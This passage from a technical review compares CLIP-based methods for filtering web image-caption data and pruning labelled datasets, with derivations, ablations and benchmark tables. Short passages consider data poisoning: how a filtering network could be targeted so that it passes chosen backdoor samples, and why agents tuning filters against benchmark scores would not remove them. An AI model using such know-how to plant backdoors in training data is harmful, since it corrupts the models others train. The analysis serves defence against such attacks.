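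The correction uses the same encoders, so it doesn't stop CLIP from reading text. A book cover captioned with its printed title would probably still rank high, because the title fits few other images. The method also inherits the assumption that every other caption in the batch is wrong, so a good pair can lose points if the batch contains a similar one.

### Learning what is useful from a target task

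Data filtering networks and negCLIPLoss both assume that a well-matched pair is a useful one. Shechter and Carmon's method, FLYT (Filter Like You Test), instead tries to learn directly which pairs improve a model. It trains two models together: a scoring model, which rates pairs, and a reference model, which is an ordinary CLIP model. Each step works like this:

1. The scoring model gives every pair in a batch a number, and a formula turns these numbers into positive weights that add up to 1.
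2. The reference model takes one training step on the batch, in which pairs with larger weights count for more.
3. The updated reference model classifies a batch of labelled ImageNet images, which gives an error.
4. The training code works out how that error would have changed if each weight had been slightly different, and adjusts the scoring model accordingly.

If a larger weight for some pair would have reduced the error on ImageNet, the scoring model learns to rate such pairs higher. The weighted loss in step 2, for matching images to captions, is

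$$-\sum_i w_i\log\frac{w_i\,e^{t\,x_i\cdot y_i}}{\sum_j w_j\,e^{t\,x_i\cdot y_j}}$$

and a second term does the same for matching captions to images. The weight $w_i$ appears both outside and inside the logarithm. A pair with weight 0 therefore has no influence at all, either as an example to learn or as a wrong answer for other pairs, exactly as if a filter had removed it.

On its own, FLYT did not beat the best earlier filters. Shechter and Carmon had to keep OpenAI's encoders fixed and train only a small network on top of them. When they trained the whole scoring model, a model trained on the data it selected scored 13.5% on ImageNet, worse than with no filtering.

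Using the same procedure to combine existing filters gave better results. This version, M-FLYT, takes 12 scores for each pair, including plain CLIP scores, negCLIPLoss, and scores from two filtering networks and FLYT itself, and learns how much weight to give each. The filtering network with extra training on ImageNet and captioned photos got the largest weight, 0.80. FLYT came second with 0.65, and the plain score from ViT-B/32 got only 0.08.

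The last component sets how often each pair appears in training. Most filters keep a fixed set and repeat every pair equally often. Shechter and Carmon instead draw pairs at random, favouring those with higher scores, and subtract a penalty from a pair's score each time they draw it. With their best penalty, 0.15, each draw cuts the pair's relative chance of being drawn again by about 14%, though some pairs still appear up to 56 times.

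### How the corrected filters compare

On DataComp's medium pool, Gadre and colleagues reached 17.6% on ImageNet without filtering and 27.3% with the top 30% by CLIP score. Shechter and Carmon could download only 119 million of the 128 million pairs, so they retrained models on other groups' published selections, restricted to the pairs they had. Their results, in per cent, allow a fairer comparison:

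| Selection from the same 119 million pairs | ImageNet | All 38 tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Top 20% by plain CLIP score (ViT-L/14) | 26.7 | 31.7 |
| FLYT alone | 31.6 | 32.3 |
| negCLIPLoss, then similarity to ImageNet | 33.3 | 35.2 |
| M-FLYT (12 scores combined) | 35.9 | 37.1 |
| Fang and colleagues' filtering network | 36.7 | 36.4 |
| Filtering network, negCLIPLoss and a third filter, joined | 38.1 | 37.8 |
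| M-FLYT with the repetition penalty | 40.1 | 37.5 |

The 40.1% that people quote for FLYT is the result of the full combination in the last row. The penalty alone added 4.2 points on ImageNet but only 0.4 on the average of all tasks, and the joined selection does just as well on that average. Yu and colleagues trained at least ten models for each of their settings, and the average over the 38 tasks had a standard deviation of 0.3 to 0.4 points, so differences of that size in the last column mean little.

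In the joined selection in the table, a pair that all three filters chose also appears three times as often as a pair that only one filter chose. Part of the progress since 2023 thus comes from repeating good pairs rather than from recognising them more accurately. M-FLYT has the practical advantage of using only public resources, whereas Fang and colleagues did not release the checked captions used for their best network.

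Missing links also affect the results. The filtering network's selection gave 37.1% on the full pool and 36.7% on 119 million pairs. When Wang and colleagues tested it in 2024, they could download only 99.6 million pairs and got 34.4%. The top 30% by CLIP score gave 25.5%. A new filter tested on today's links is therefore at a disadvantage against figures from 2023, and a fair comparison requires rerunning the old filters on the same pairs.

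### Filters from late 2025 and 2026

Wang and colleagues trained their filter, UniFilter, on captions of deliberately varied quality. Claude 3 Sonnet, a language model that accepts images, wrote the captions for 40,000 web images at four levels. The worst were unrelated to the image, the next had major errors, the third had a single wrong detail, and the best were full and accurate. UniFilter learned to predict the level as a number from 0 to 3. The captions with a single wrong detail target the kind of small error that the CLIP score often misses.

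On the 99.6 million pairs, UniFilter's best ImageNet result was 31.1%, better than the plain CLIP score but worse than the filtering network. It did better than both on retrieval. Wang and colleagues also used each filter's selection to train language models that accept images, and tested them with questions about pictures. The models averaged 31.3% correct with UniFilter's selection and 28.7% with the filtering network's. DataComp's ranking of filters may therefore not hold for such multimodal models, which many developers now build.

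*What Does the Caption Really Say?* (2026) tests captions phrase by phrase. For each phrase, the method replaces the main noun with a made-up word of the same length in tokens and measures the drop in CLIP score. If "a dog on a red sofa" scores the same after "sofa" is replaced, that part of the caption contributed nothing to the match. The method averages the drops over all phrases in a caption and keeps the captions with the largest average.

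In a test of whether models understand relations between objects, training on the resulting half of CC3M gave a score 1.9 points higher than training on the full set, and 1.0 point higher than training on a half chosen by CLIP score. CC3M is small and fairly clean, and nobody has yet shown that the gain carries over to a raw web crawl. Printed words could cause errors here too. If "sofa" appears in large letters in an advertisement, replacing the word in the caption would presumably lower the score sharply, which would make the method more likely to keep the pair.

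Nicolicioiu and colleagues tested their self-filtering method, in which a model reweights its own training data, by training a new model from scratch on the final mix. It reached 9.9% on ImageNet, against 9.8% for a similar mix based on OpenAI's scores. That is a good result for a method that starts from scratch, but it comes from DataComp's smallest pool, and the comparison leaves out the computing time for scoring.

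AI agents can now write filters. Kang and colleagues, whose agent beat the top-30% cut on DataComp's smallest pool, ran more than 500 rounds in which agents wrote a selection script, saw the test results and revised it. Fewer than 10 rounds crashed because of an agent's mistake. Most of their experiments concern data for training models to answer questions about images. In these, Claude Code averaged 33.7% after ten rounds, compared with 31.9% for random selection and 33.3% for the best published method they tested.

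The agents were better at running experiments than at having ideas. They mostly adjusted proportions and thresholds within one approach, even when they had summaries of relevant papers. When Kang and colleagues required them to cite and adapt a published method in every round, the results improved, and one agent's selection beat published methods that used ten times as much data. The models in these tests, such as Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.4, are no longer the strongest available, so newer agents may need less prompting.

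An automatic check in this setup rejects selections that contain the test questions but does not screen for poisoned samples. An agent that sees only benchmark scores has no reason to remove samples that plant a well-made backdoor, because they leave those scores unchanged.

### Contaminating the filter's own training data

Fang and colleagues tested what happens when a filtering network's own training data is less clean. They started with 10 million pairs from CC12M and replaced a growing share with unfiltered pairs from Common Crawl, until no CC12M pairs remained. At each stage they trained a filter on the mixture, used it to select data from DataComp's medium pool, and trained a new model on the selection. They then measured the ImageNet accuracy of both the filter and the new model.

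The filter's own accuracy fell gradually as the share of unfiltered pairs in its training data grew, but even a small share made the data it selected only slightly better than no filtering. Data selected by a filter trained on clean CC12M pairs led to 28.9% accuracy on ImageNet, compared with 17.6% for the unfiltered pool.

Fang and colleagues do not establish why training on mismatched pairs can ruin a model's filtering long before its classification, but a difference between the tasks may explain it. To classify a photo, the model only has to score the right class above the others. To filter, it has to score good pairs above bad ones across millions of unrelated images. Training on mismatched pairs teaches the model to raise the scores of such pairs, which could make them harder to tell apart from good ones.

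The damage may not be permanent. Nicolicioiu and colleagues trained a first model entirely on unfiltered pairs, used it to select data for a second model, and continued in this way. The average over 38 tasks rose from 13.5% for the first model to 14.6%, 15.4% and then 15.6%, close to the 15.8% that they got by filtering with OpenAI's CLIP. The first selection alone closed nearly half of the gap, which is better than Fang and colleagues' result would suggest, and the later rounds closed most of the rest. (The two experiments used different pools and measures, so the comparison is a loose one.)

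Fang and colleagues call the contaminated sets "poisoned", but they mean ordinary web noise, not pairs designed to do harm. The experiment therefore shows that a filter is fragile, but not that an attacker can control it. An attacker would usually want a filter that works normally on almost everything and lets a few chosen samples through, rather than one that collapses. The experiment doesn't show whether a small number of crafted pairs could produce such a filter.

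The filter would be an attractive target for an attacker because one small model determines what much larger models learn from. Fang and colleagues trained their network on 357 million pairs, then used it to select 2 billion pairs from 12.8 billion. The usual check, accuracy on ImageNet, would be a poor safeguard because a filter can still score well after its selections have become nearly useless. To notice the problem, a dataset builder would have to train a model on the selected data, and even that would reveal only a general loss of quality. Outsiders also can't inspect the training data for OpenAI's CLIP, the most widely used filter, because OpenAI has never released it.

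## Choosing a subset of a labelled dataset with CLIP

Yang and colleagues score each image in a labelled dataset for diversity and for how well it fits the class text. They then run an optimisation step meant to choose images as a group, but their published equations show that this step amounts to sorting the images by a weighted sum of the two scores.

### Selection without text

Most earlier methods use only the images and labels, usually through a classifier trained on the dataset itself. Four of them are common baselines:

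- EL2N measures the error in the classifier's predictions early in training, and selection keeps the images with the largest errors.
- Forgetting counts how often the classifier gets an image wrong after having got it right. *An Empirical Study of Example Forgetting during Deep Neural Network Learning* (2018) found that removing "unforgettable" images did not hurt the final model.
- Herding adds images one at a time so that the average of the subset stays close to the average of the class.
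- Moderate, which Xia, Liu and colleagues, in *Moderate Coreset*, introduced, keeps images whose distance from the class centre is close to the median, so it avoids both the most typical images and the oddest.

EL2N shows how such methods fail to distinguish hard images from mislabelled ones. The score is the length of the difference between the predicted probabilities and the label. Suppose a classifier gives a goldfish photo probabilities of 0.9 for goldfish, 0.1 for cat and 0 for car. If the label is "goldfish", the score is √(0.1² + 0.1²) ≈ 0.14. If the label is wrongly "car", the score is √(0.9² + 0.1² + 1²) ≈ 1.35, close to the maximum of 1.41, so the photo would be among the first that EL2N keeps. Hard images also score highly. *Deep Learning on a Data Diet* (2021) describes the top-scoring images in CIFAR-10 as blurrier, taken from strange angles or set against unexpected backgrounds.

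Keeping the hardest images works particularly badly when the subset is small. In *Are Coreset Selection Methods Worth Their Cost?*, Liu and Han (2026) selected 5% of CIFAR-10 using EL2N scores computed after one epoch (one pass over the data), and a model trained on that subset reached 15.0% accuracy. The worst of 30 random subsets of the same size gave 55.5%. The Forgetting method, which also favours hard images, often ranked first when they kept at least half of the data, but at those sizes the choice of method made little difference.

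They also counted selection time towards each method's total time. At 16 time budgets on two datasets, none of these methods beat simple alternatives such as training on a random subset, or on all the data for fewer epochs. Scanning the full dataset takes nearly all of the selection time, so choosing a smaller subset does not make selection much faster. Their benchmark does not include CLIP-based selection, but that also has to process every image.

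Published results for Herding need some caution, because Liu and Han found a sign error in a widely used implementation that made it pick the farthest image at each step instead of the nearest. Correcting the error raised the accuracy of a model trained on 10% of CIFAR-10 from 66.4% to 72.2%. Yang and colleagues may have used code with the same error. Their Herding subset contained 35% wrong labels, compared with 20% in the full dataset, whereas a method that stays close to the class average should pick fewer wrong labels than random selection.

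### Adapting CLIP and scoring each image

OpenAI trained CLIP on web images, which differ considerably from CIFAR's 32-by-32-pixel images. Yang and colleagues therefore place an adapter, a small network that takes a vector and returns another of the same length, after each of CLIP's two encoders. They freeze CLIP's weights and train the adapters for 30 epochs with the InfoNCE loss. This is the same kind of contrastive loss that OpenAI used to train CLIP, but with class texts in place of captions.

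The adapters learn from the dataset's own labels, including any wrong ones, but they probably can't memorise many of the wrong ones because they are small and the encoders stay fixed.

The first score is the Semantic Alignment Score (SAS). For image $I_i$ with class text $T_i$, it is

$$S_{A,i}=\cos\big(A_I(E_I(I_i)),\;A_T(E_T(T_i))\big)$$

where $E_I$ and $E_T$ are CLIP's encoders and $A_I$ and $A_T$ are the adapters. It is an ordinary CLIP score, except that both vectors pass through an adapter first.

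The second is the Sample Diversity Score (SDS), the average distance from an image to its k nearest neighbours in the same class:

$$S_{D,i}=\frac{1}{k}\sum_{I_j\in \mathrm{KNN}(I_i)}\big\|A_I(E_I(I_i))-A_I(E_I(I_j))\big\|$$

Yang and colleagues usually set k to 10% of the images in a class, which is 50 for CIFAR-100. A low SDS means an image has many close neighbours that could replace it.

With k = 50, however, SDS is not very good at finding duplicates. If an image has one exact copy and its other neighbours are about equally far away, the copy changes one of 50 distances to zero and lowers the score by only about 2%. SDS therefore measures how crowded an image's surroundings are, and two identical images in a sparse region would both look diverse.

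### From scores to a selection

The method gives each image a number $d_i$, which the sigmoid function $\sigma(d)=1/(1+e^{-d})$ converts to a value between 0 and 1. The method selects an image if this value is above 0.5, that is, if $d_i$ is above 0. Every $d_i$ starts at 1, so the method initially selects the whole dataset.

It then adjusts these numbers by gradient descent to reduce three losses. The first two reward it for selecting images with a high SAS and a high SDS:

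$$\mathcal{L}_{sa}=-\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\sigma(d_i)\,S_{A,i}\qquad\qquad \mathcal{L}_{sd}=-\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\sigma(d_i)\,S_{D,i}$$

The third is the gap between the share of images selected so far and the target selection ratio $s_r$:

$$\mathcal{L}_{s}=\sqrt{\Big[\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\mathrm{STE}\big[\mathbb{1}(\sigma(d_i)>0.5)\big]-s_r\Big]^2}$$

The symbol $\mathbb{1}$ is 1 if the condition in brackets holds and 0 otherwise, so the sum counts the selected images. Taking the square root of a square removes any minus sign.

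Gradient descent can't optimise a plain count, because a tiny change in $d_i$ almost never changes the count, so the gradient is zero. The straight-through estimator (STE), a standard workaround, uses the true count to compute the loss but replaces the jump from 0 to 1 with a straight line to compute the gradient. Gradient descent can then move each $d_i$ in the right direction, even one far from the threshold.

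The total loss is

$$\mathcal{L}=\mathcal{L}_{sa}+\alpha\,\mathcal{L}_{sd}+\beta\,\mathcal{L}_{s}$$

with α equal to the selection ratio and β usually 2. Diversity thus counts for less when the subset is small. The optimisation stops as soon as $\mathcal{L}_s$ is no larger than a threshold θ of 0.0005. If the aim is to keep 40,000 of 50,000 images, any number from 39,975 to 40,025 will do. Making the threshold ten times stricter on Tiny-ImageNet, a set of small pictures in 200 classes, changed accuracy by less than half a point.

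### A class of five pictures

In an invented example, a dataset has a single class, "goldfish", with five pictures. Ten per cent of five is less than one image, so k is 1 and SDS is simply the distance to the nearest neighbour. The last two columns show SAS + α × SDS when keeping three pictures and when keeping two:

| Picture | SAS | SDS | Keep 3 of 5 (α = 0.6) | Keep 2 of 5 (α = 0.4) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
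| Typical goldfish | 0.80 | 0.10 | 0.86, kept | 0.84, kept |
| Near-duplicate of it | 0.79 | 0.10 | 0.85, kept | 0.83, kept |
| Unusual goldfish | 0.55 | 0.60 | 0.91, kept | 0.79 |
| Blurred goldfish | 0.45 | 0.50 | 0.75 | 0.65 |
| Cat labelled "goldfish" | 0.10 | 0.90 | 0.64 | 0.46 |

The cat has the highest SDS because it is far from every goldfish, and only its low SAS excludes it, so the method needs both scores. With three places to fill, the method also keeps the unusual goldfish, which a filter based on SAS alone would rank below the two typical ones.

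If there are two places to fill, it keeps both near-duplicates and drops the unusual goldfish. This is a poor choice because the second near-duplicate adds almost nothing to the first. SDS lowers both near-duplicates' scores, but by the same amount, and dropping one would not raise the other's score.

### Why the optimisation amounts to sorting

This is an example of what Yang and colleagues call the "group effect", where a sample's value depends on which others are in the subset. They criticise methods that take only the highest or lowest scores for ignoring this effect, and present their optimisation as the solution. However, a short derivation from their equations, which they do not give, suggests that the optimisation does not solve the problem.

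Let $v_i=S_{A,i}+\alpha S_{D,i}$. The first two losses then combine into

$$\mathcal{L}_{sa}+\alpha\,\mathcal{L}_{sd}=-\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\sigma(d_i)\,v_i$$

In the final selection every image is either in or out, so this is the sum of $v_i$ over the selected images, divided by −N. The third loss depends only on how many images are selected. If a selection of the right size includes an image with $v$ = 0.79 and leaves out one with $v$ = 0.83, swapping them lowers the total loss and leaves the number of images unchanged. The best selection is therefore the set of images with the highest $v_i$. SDS doesn't change this, because it is computed from distances to neighbours in the full dataset and so doesn't depend on which images are selected.

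*On Second-Order Group Influence Functions for Black-Box Predictions* (2019) makes the same general point about influence, an estimate of how much a training sample affects a model's prediction. If a group's influence is the sum of its members' influences, ranking the samples individually finds the most influential group. Ranking may not find that group once the formula includes interactions between pairs of samples.

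One might object that gradient descent doesn't have to reach the minimum, and that σ(d) takes values between 0 and 1 along the way. But the path leads to the same ranking. While too many images are selected, a step of plain gradient descent with learning rate η changes each $d_i$ by

$$\Delta d_i=-\frac{\eta}{N}\,\sigma(d_i)\big(1-\sigma(d_i)\big)\,(\beta-v_i)$$

Every $d_i$ starts at 1 and falls as long as β is larger than the scores. The $d_i$ of the image with the lowest $v_i$ falls fastest and drops below 0 first, followed by that of the image with the next lowest, until the selection reaches the target ratio and the process stops. Other images affect a given $d_i$ only through whether too many are still selected.

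The code that Yang and colleagues released with their ICLR 2025 paper must differ from these equations in scale, and could differ in other ways. With 50,000 images, the stated learning rate of 0.001 and a momentum of 0.9, the full 100,000 steps would lower $d_i$ by less than 0.05, but it has to fall by 1. A common scaling factor would change how fast the values fall but not their order.

The method also uses only one target ratio for the whole dataset, so nothing in the equations keeps the classes balanced. If CLIP still matches a class name poorly to its images after adaptation, all images of that class get a low SAS, and the class loses more images than others do.

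A method that really handles groups needs a term that involves several samples at once. InfoMax, from Tan, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Data Pruning by Information Maximization*, is a clear example. It chooses the subset that maximises

$$\sum_{z}X_z\,I(z)-\lambda\sum_{z,s}K_{z,s}\,X_zX_s$$

where $X_z$ is 1 if sample z is kept and 0 if not, $I(z)$ is its individual score, $K_{z,s}$ is the similarity of samples z and s, and λ sets the weight of the second term. The product $X_zX_s$ is 1 only if both samples are kept, so keeping a near-duplicate costs something only if its twin is also in the subset. In the goldfish example with two places, the near-duplicates have a combined score of 1.67, and the typical and unusual goldfish have 1.63. If the penalty for the near-duplicates were larger by more than 0.04, the better pair would win.

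Other methods account for interactions between samples in different ways. *Dataset Pruning* (2022), which Yang and colleagues cite on the group effect, removes samples whose effects on the model's parameters roughly cancel out. *Interaction-Aware Influence Functions for Group Attribution* (Heo, Yun and colleagues, 2026) derives a pairwise term from how two samples jointly change a model's error. This term discounts similar samples with the same label. In the paper's tests on small models, selection methods without the term picked most of their samples from a few classes and did worse than random selection.

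Sorting by a good score can still work well, and it is much simpler than 100,000 steps of gradient descent. If the derivation is right, any advantage of the CLIP-based method comes from the two scores and the adapters.

### Removing one part at a time

Yang and colleagues tested their method by removing parts of it and keeping 90% of each dataset. The accuracies, in per cent, are averages over three training runs:

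| Version | CIFAR-100 | Tiny-ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| Full method | 78.98 | 49.30 |
| No adapters | 78.20 | 46.68 |
| No SAS loss | 78.42 | 46.79 |
| No SDS loss | 78.85 | 49.14 |
| No ratio loss | 78.48 | 46.01 |
| No adapters, no SAS loss | 78.11 | 47.23 |
| No adapters, no SAS or SDS loss | 77.47 | 45.69 |

The adapters and SAS matter most, at least on Tiny-ImageNet, where removing either lowered accuracy by about 2.5 points. They also seem to depend on each other. Without the adapters, removing SAS as well raised accuracy on Tiny-ImageNet from 46.68% to 47.23%, so the alignment score of unadapted CLIP did not help there.

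Removing SDS lowered performance by less than 0.2 points on both datasets. Diversity may matter more in smaller subsets, since keeping 90% of a dataset preserves most of its variety. But the method gives SDS less weight in small subsets, and these ablations don't include any.

The effect of removing the ratio loss is harder to explain. Without it, nothing pushes the selection towards the target size, so Yang and colleagues sorted the images by $d_i$ and kept the top 90%. Accuracy on Tiny-ImageNet fell by 3.3 points, far more than the variation between training runs. They conclude that the method had become purely score-based selection and no longer handled the group effect.

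According to the equations, the two versions should select the same images. Without the ratio loss, every $d_i$ with a positive $v_i$ rises, and those with a higher $v_i$ rise faster. Sorting by $d_i$ should therefore give the same order as sorting by $v_i$, and the full method also gives that order. The drop must have a cause that the equations don't describe.

One possible cause is rounding. If the changes to $d_i$ are too small for the computer's number format, many images end up with the same value, and sorting puts them in an arbitrary order. The Tiny-ImageNet result fits this. The version without the ratio loss reached 46.01%, about the same as the 45.69% of the version with no scores, which could only choose arbitrarily. On CIFAR-100, though, the two versions are a full point apart.

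A direct test would be to sort the images by SAS + α × SDS, keep the top 90%, and compare them with the images the full method selects. The published ablations do not include this test. If the two sets match, the ratio loss is just a complicated way to pick a cut-off; otherwise, the code contains something the paper leaves out.

### Does the text matter?

To test whether the class text is useful, Yang and colleagues replaced it with the average image vector of the class. They did this with 20% of the labels wrong, on what appears from the accuracies to be CIFAR-100. When they kept 20% of the images, accuracy fell from 46.05% to 28.42%, and when they kept 30%, it fell from 58.34% to 38.35%. (Their main text gives the first drop as 46.05% to 16.39%, but in the full results 16.39% is a measure of how many wrong labels got through.)

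That measure is probably the share of all wrong labels that were kept, although the paper describes it as the share of wrong labels in the selected set. In the test with 70% wrong labels, the figure for the average-image version was 20.2% when keeping 20% of the data and 30.2% when keeping 30%, whereas about 70% of the labels in a random subset would be wrong. If so, the average-image version did no better than random selection at avoiding wrong labels.

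The failure of class averages is surprising, because Moderate also compares images with a class centre and uses no text, yet in another of the same paper's tests, with 20% wrong labels, only 0.3% of the labels it selected were wrong. The failure may come from how the average was put into the formula. Cosine similarity, which falls as the match gets worse, was replaced with a distance, which rises. The test shows that class text works well for finding wrong labels, but it doesn't show that images alone would fail.

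### Choosing again in every epoch

The method above selects a subset once, before training. A follow-up by some of the same researchers, *Multimodal-Guided Dynamic Dataset Pruning for Robust and Efficient Data-Centric Learning* (Yang, Li and colleagues, 2025), selects a new one in every epoch. It again adapts CLIP with small linear layers and compares each image with its class text, but combines the resulting score with the image's current loss in the model being trained. The CLIP score is meant to distinguish hard images from mislabelled ones, since both have a high loss.

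Each image has a score $s_i$ that changes during training so as to reduce

$$\frac{1}{\|s\|_0}\sum_i s_i\,(\lambda\,c_i-\ell_i)$$

where $c_i$ is the CLIP similarity, $\ell_i$ is the model's loss on the image, λ is a constant and $\|s\|_0$ is the number of non-zero scores. The method then keeps the images whose scores are closest to the median. This drops images with a high loss and a poor match to their label, which are probably errors, along with images that match well and are already easy for the model.

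Minimising this formula as printed lowers the scores of well-matched images, although the paper describes the opposite. The sign doesn't affect a selection around the median, because reversing all the scores leaves the same images in the middle. The formula is again a sum over single images, so it doesn't account for near-duplicates among the selected images, but a new selection in each epoch at least gives other images a chance to appear.

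This version no longer reduces storage, because the full dataset has to stay available throughout training. It also still depends on how well CLIP works for the subject. The paper says CLIP's training data may have included too few medical images and scientific diagrams, and suggests using encoders adapted to those fields.

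## Measured gains from the selected labelled subsets

The CLIP-selected subsets help most when many of the labels are wrong. On clean data, a model trained on 90% of the images does about as well as one trained on all of them, and a method from the same laboratory gets similar results without CLIP.

### When a fifth of the labels are wrong

Yang and colleagues gave 20% of the images in CIFAR-100 and Tiny-ImageNet a random wrong label. They selected 20% or 30% of each dataset with their own method and ten others, then trained a ResNet-50, a standard image classifier, on each subset. These are the averages over three runs for the most informative methods, in per cent:

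| Method | Wrong labels in the CIFAR-100 subset (20% / 30% kept) | CIFAR-100, 20% kept | CIFAR-100, 30% kept | Tiny-ImageNet, 20% kept | Tiny-ImageNet, 30% kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP-based method | 0.25 / 0.32 | 46.05 | 58.34 | 26.09 | 33.13 |
| Herding | 35.00 / 30.56 | 42.29 | 50.52 | 18.98 | 24.23 |
| Moderate | 0.30 / 0.31 | 40.25 | 48.53 | 19.64 | 24.96 |
| Random | 20.80 / 19.83 | 34.47 | 43.26 | 17.78 | 23.88 |
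| GraNd | 5.00 / 5.14 | 31.72 | 42.80 | 18.28 | 23.72 |
| MoSo | 7.78 / 8.82 | 31.01 | 43.73 | 21.55 | 27.80 |
| Glister | 21.21 / 21.95 | 28.51 | 43.16 | 21.61 | 25.45 |

GraNd scores an image by how strongly it changes the model early in training, and MoSo scores it by how much the model's error would change if the image were left out of training. Glister searches for the subset that produces the best model.

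On CIFAR-100, the CLIP-based method beats the next best method, Herding, by 3.76 points when keeping 20% of the data and by 7.82 points when keeping 30%. On Tiny-ImageNet, it beats Glister by 4.48 points and MoSo by 5.33. The margins stated in the paper's text don't match any lead over the best baseline in the table. The introduction gives 8.13 points for CIFAR-100, a later passage gives "over 10.12%", and both give 4.41 for Tiny-ImageNet. The CIFAR-100 leads in the table could be too large if the Herding subsets came from code with the sign error that Liu and Han found.

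Only about 25 of the 10,000 images in the smaller CIFAR-100 subset had a wrong label, compared with about 2,000 in a random subset. But this can't be the only reason for the higher accuracy. Moderate let through just as few wrong labels, without using any text, and still scored 5.8 and 9.8 points lower. Herding came second on CIFAR-100 despite having more wrong labels than a random subset. Which correctly labelled images a method keeps evidently matters a great deal. Moderate keeps those at a middling distance from the class centre, which may leave out too much of each class.

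When the CLIP-based method kept 20% of CIFAR-100, accuracy was 46.05% with a fifth of the labels wrong, but 52.56% with half wrong and 51.50% with 70% wrong. One possible explanation is that the method favours typical images too strongly. With a fifth of the labels wrong, 40,000 images are correctly labelled, and the method can fill its 10,000 places with the most typical ones. With 70% wrong, only 15,000 are correctly labelled, so it has to include less typical images as well. If this is right, its ranking is excellent for separating correct labels from wrong ones but less good for choosing among correctly labelled images.

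The comparison also lacks an obvious baseline, training on the whole dataset with the wrong labels included. *CLIPCleaner* (Feng, Tzimiropoulos and Patras, 2024) lists an accuracy of 62.0% for such training on CIFAR-100 when 20% of the labels are wrong, which is better than either CLIP-selected subset. With half of the labels wrong, accuracy is 46.7%, below the 52.56% and 60.72% of the CLIP-selected subsets. These comparisons are rough because the networks and training schedules differ, but they suggest that discarding 70% or 80% of the images improves accuracy only if the labels are very bad, and that with fewer errors it mainly saves training time.

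Removing fewer images would probably suit a dataset with fewer errors. *Lightweight Dataset Pruning without Full Training via Example Difficulty and Prediction Uncertainty* (2025) selects images without CLIP, based on how a model's predictions change during training. On a version of CIFAR-100 with wrong labels, keeping 80% of the images gave 67.5% accuracy, compared with 56.3% for a random subset of the same size.

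### Damaged pictures

In another test, Yang and colleagues damaged 5%, 10% or 20% of the training images and left the labels unchanged. They used five kinds of damage: random noise, a covered patch, low resolution, fog and motion blur. Their method did better than the others at all three rates. They credit the alignment score, because a damaged image matches its class text less well and so is less likely to be selected.

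Filtering out damaged images is useful if the damage is an accident of data collection. But a driving system, for example, has to recognise cars in fog, and removing foggy photos from its training data could make it worse at that.

### Clean data and other networks

A subset is more useful if it also works for networks other than the one that its makers had in mind. Yang and colleagues therefore trained several kinds of network on their subsets of clean data. Accuracies are in per cent:

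| Network | Dataset | 80% kept | 90% kept | All data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | CIFAR-10 | 96.11 | 96.53 | 96.12 |
| ViT-Small | CIFAR-10 | 82.32 | 84.26 | 84.00 |
| ResNet-50 | Tiny-ImageNet | 47.41 | 49.30 | 49.36 |
| VGG-16 | Tiny-ImageNet | 52.25 | 56.34 | 57.23 |
| DenseNet-121 | Tiny-ImageNet | 60.93 | 61.59 | 62.22 |
| ViT-Base | ImageNet | 81.13 | 81.46 | 81.46 |
| ViT-Large | ImageNet | 84.37 | 84.74 | 84.59 |
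| Swin-T | ImageNet | 78.05 | 78.63 | 78.31 |

With 80% of the data, every network did slightly worse than with all of it. With 90%, four did better, three did worse and ViT-Base did equally well. Most of these differences are small. VGG-16 scored 0.89 points lower, but its accuracy on the 90% subset had a standard deviation of 2.93 points over the three runs, so the drop could easily be chance. DenseNet-121 scored 0.63 points lower, but its results varied much less, so that drop is probably real.

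The three ImageNet results at the bottom need more caution. Yang and colleagues ran each experiment only once. They also fine-tuned these three networks from pretrained weights, which may already contain much of what the networks would have learned from the discarded images.

The CLIP-based method doesn't always beat the alternatives on clean data. On CIFAR-10, three other methods did better when keeping 60% of the images, and four did better at 70%. The best at 70%, CG-Score, reached 95.87% accuracy, compared with 95.43% for the CLIP-based method.

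*RL-Selector* (Yang, Li and colleagues, 2025) gets similar results without CLIP, using reinforcement learning to find images that are redundant because others in the class resemble them. Its Tiny-ImageNet table repeats the same baseline figures, so the two methods are fairly easy to compare. With 90% of the data, RL-Selector reached 57.64% on VGG-16 and 61.62% on DenseNet-121, against 56.34% and 61.59% for the CLIP-based method. With 70%, the CLIP-based method was ahead by 0.89 and 0.11 points. CLIP therefore seems to add little over a good image-only method on clean data.

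The compute savings are modest at these subset sizes. Training on 90% of ImageNet reduced compute by about 10%, and training on 80% reduced it by about 21%. Selection took 0.40 hours for CIFAR-10 and 0.76 hours for Tiny-ImageNet on four older graphics cards, which was faster than MoSo or Glister but slower than EL2N. Selection time matters less for someone who will train many models on the same subset.

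Training a single model on all the data for 10% fewer epochs would also save 10% of the training compute, but Yang and colleagues don't test this. Liu and Han compared methods on ImageNet at about 18 GPU-hours each. Shortened training on all the data reached 66.17% accuracy, a class-balanced random subset reached 65.83%, and Herding reached 64.12%. Selection took up 5.45 of Herding's GPU-hours.

### Harder versions of ImageNet

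To test generalisation, Yang and colleagues trained two networks on ImageNet subsets and tested them on three harder sets. ImageNet-A contains photos that its makers collected because a ResNet-50 got them wrong. ImageNet-R contains paintings, cartoons and other renditions, and ImageNet-Hard gathers images that many models fail on. The results, in per cent:

| Test set | Network | 80% kept | 90% kept | All data |
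|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet-A | ResNet-18 | 1.65 | 2.04 | 1.12 |
| ImageNet-A | ResNet-50 | 3.17 | 3.31 | 3.09 |
| ImageNet-R | ResNet-18 | 32.99 | 33.70 | 33.03 |
| ImageNet-R | ResNet-50 | 36.60 | 37.11 | 36.16 |
| ImageNet-Hard | ResNet-18 | 10.89 | 11.33 | 10.85 |
| ImageNet-Hard | ResNet-50 | 14.75 | 14.98 | 14.75 |

All six results with 90% of the data are better than those with the full set, which is encouraging. But the gains are small, and each case was run only once, so there are no error bars. ResNet-50 gains 0.22 points on ImageNet-A, which is about 16 more correct answers on 7,500 photos. The 0.95-point gain on ImageNet-R is more convincing.

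The *RL-Selector* paper includes the same tests of a ResNet-50 trained on all of ImageNet, which gives a rough idea of how much such figures vary. Its full-data result on ImageNet-Hard is 14.62%, compared with 14.75% in the CLIP paper. These two baselines should be equal, so the 0.13-point difference makes a gain of 0.23 points hard to interpret. RL-Selector's 90% subset gained 0.10 points on ImageNet-A, 0.66 on ImageNet-R and 0.19 on ImageNet-Hard, so most of the benefit doesn't seem to depend on CLIP.

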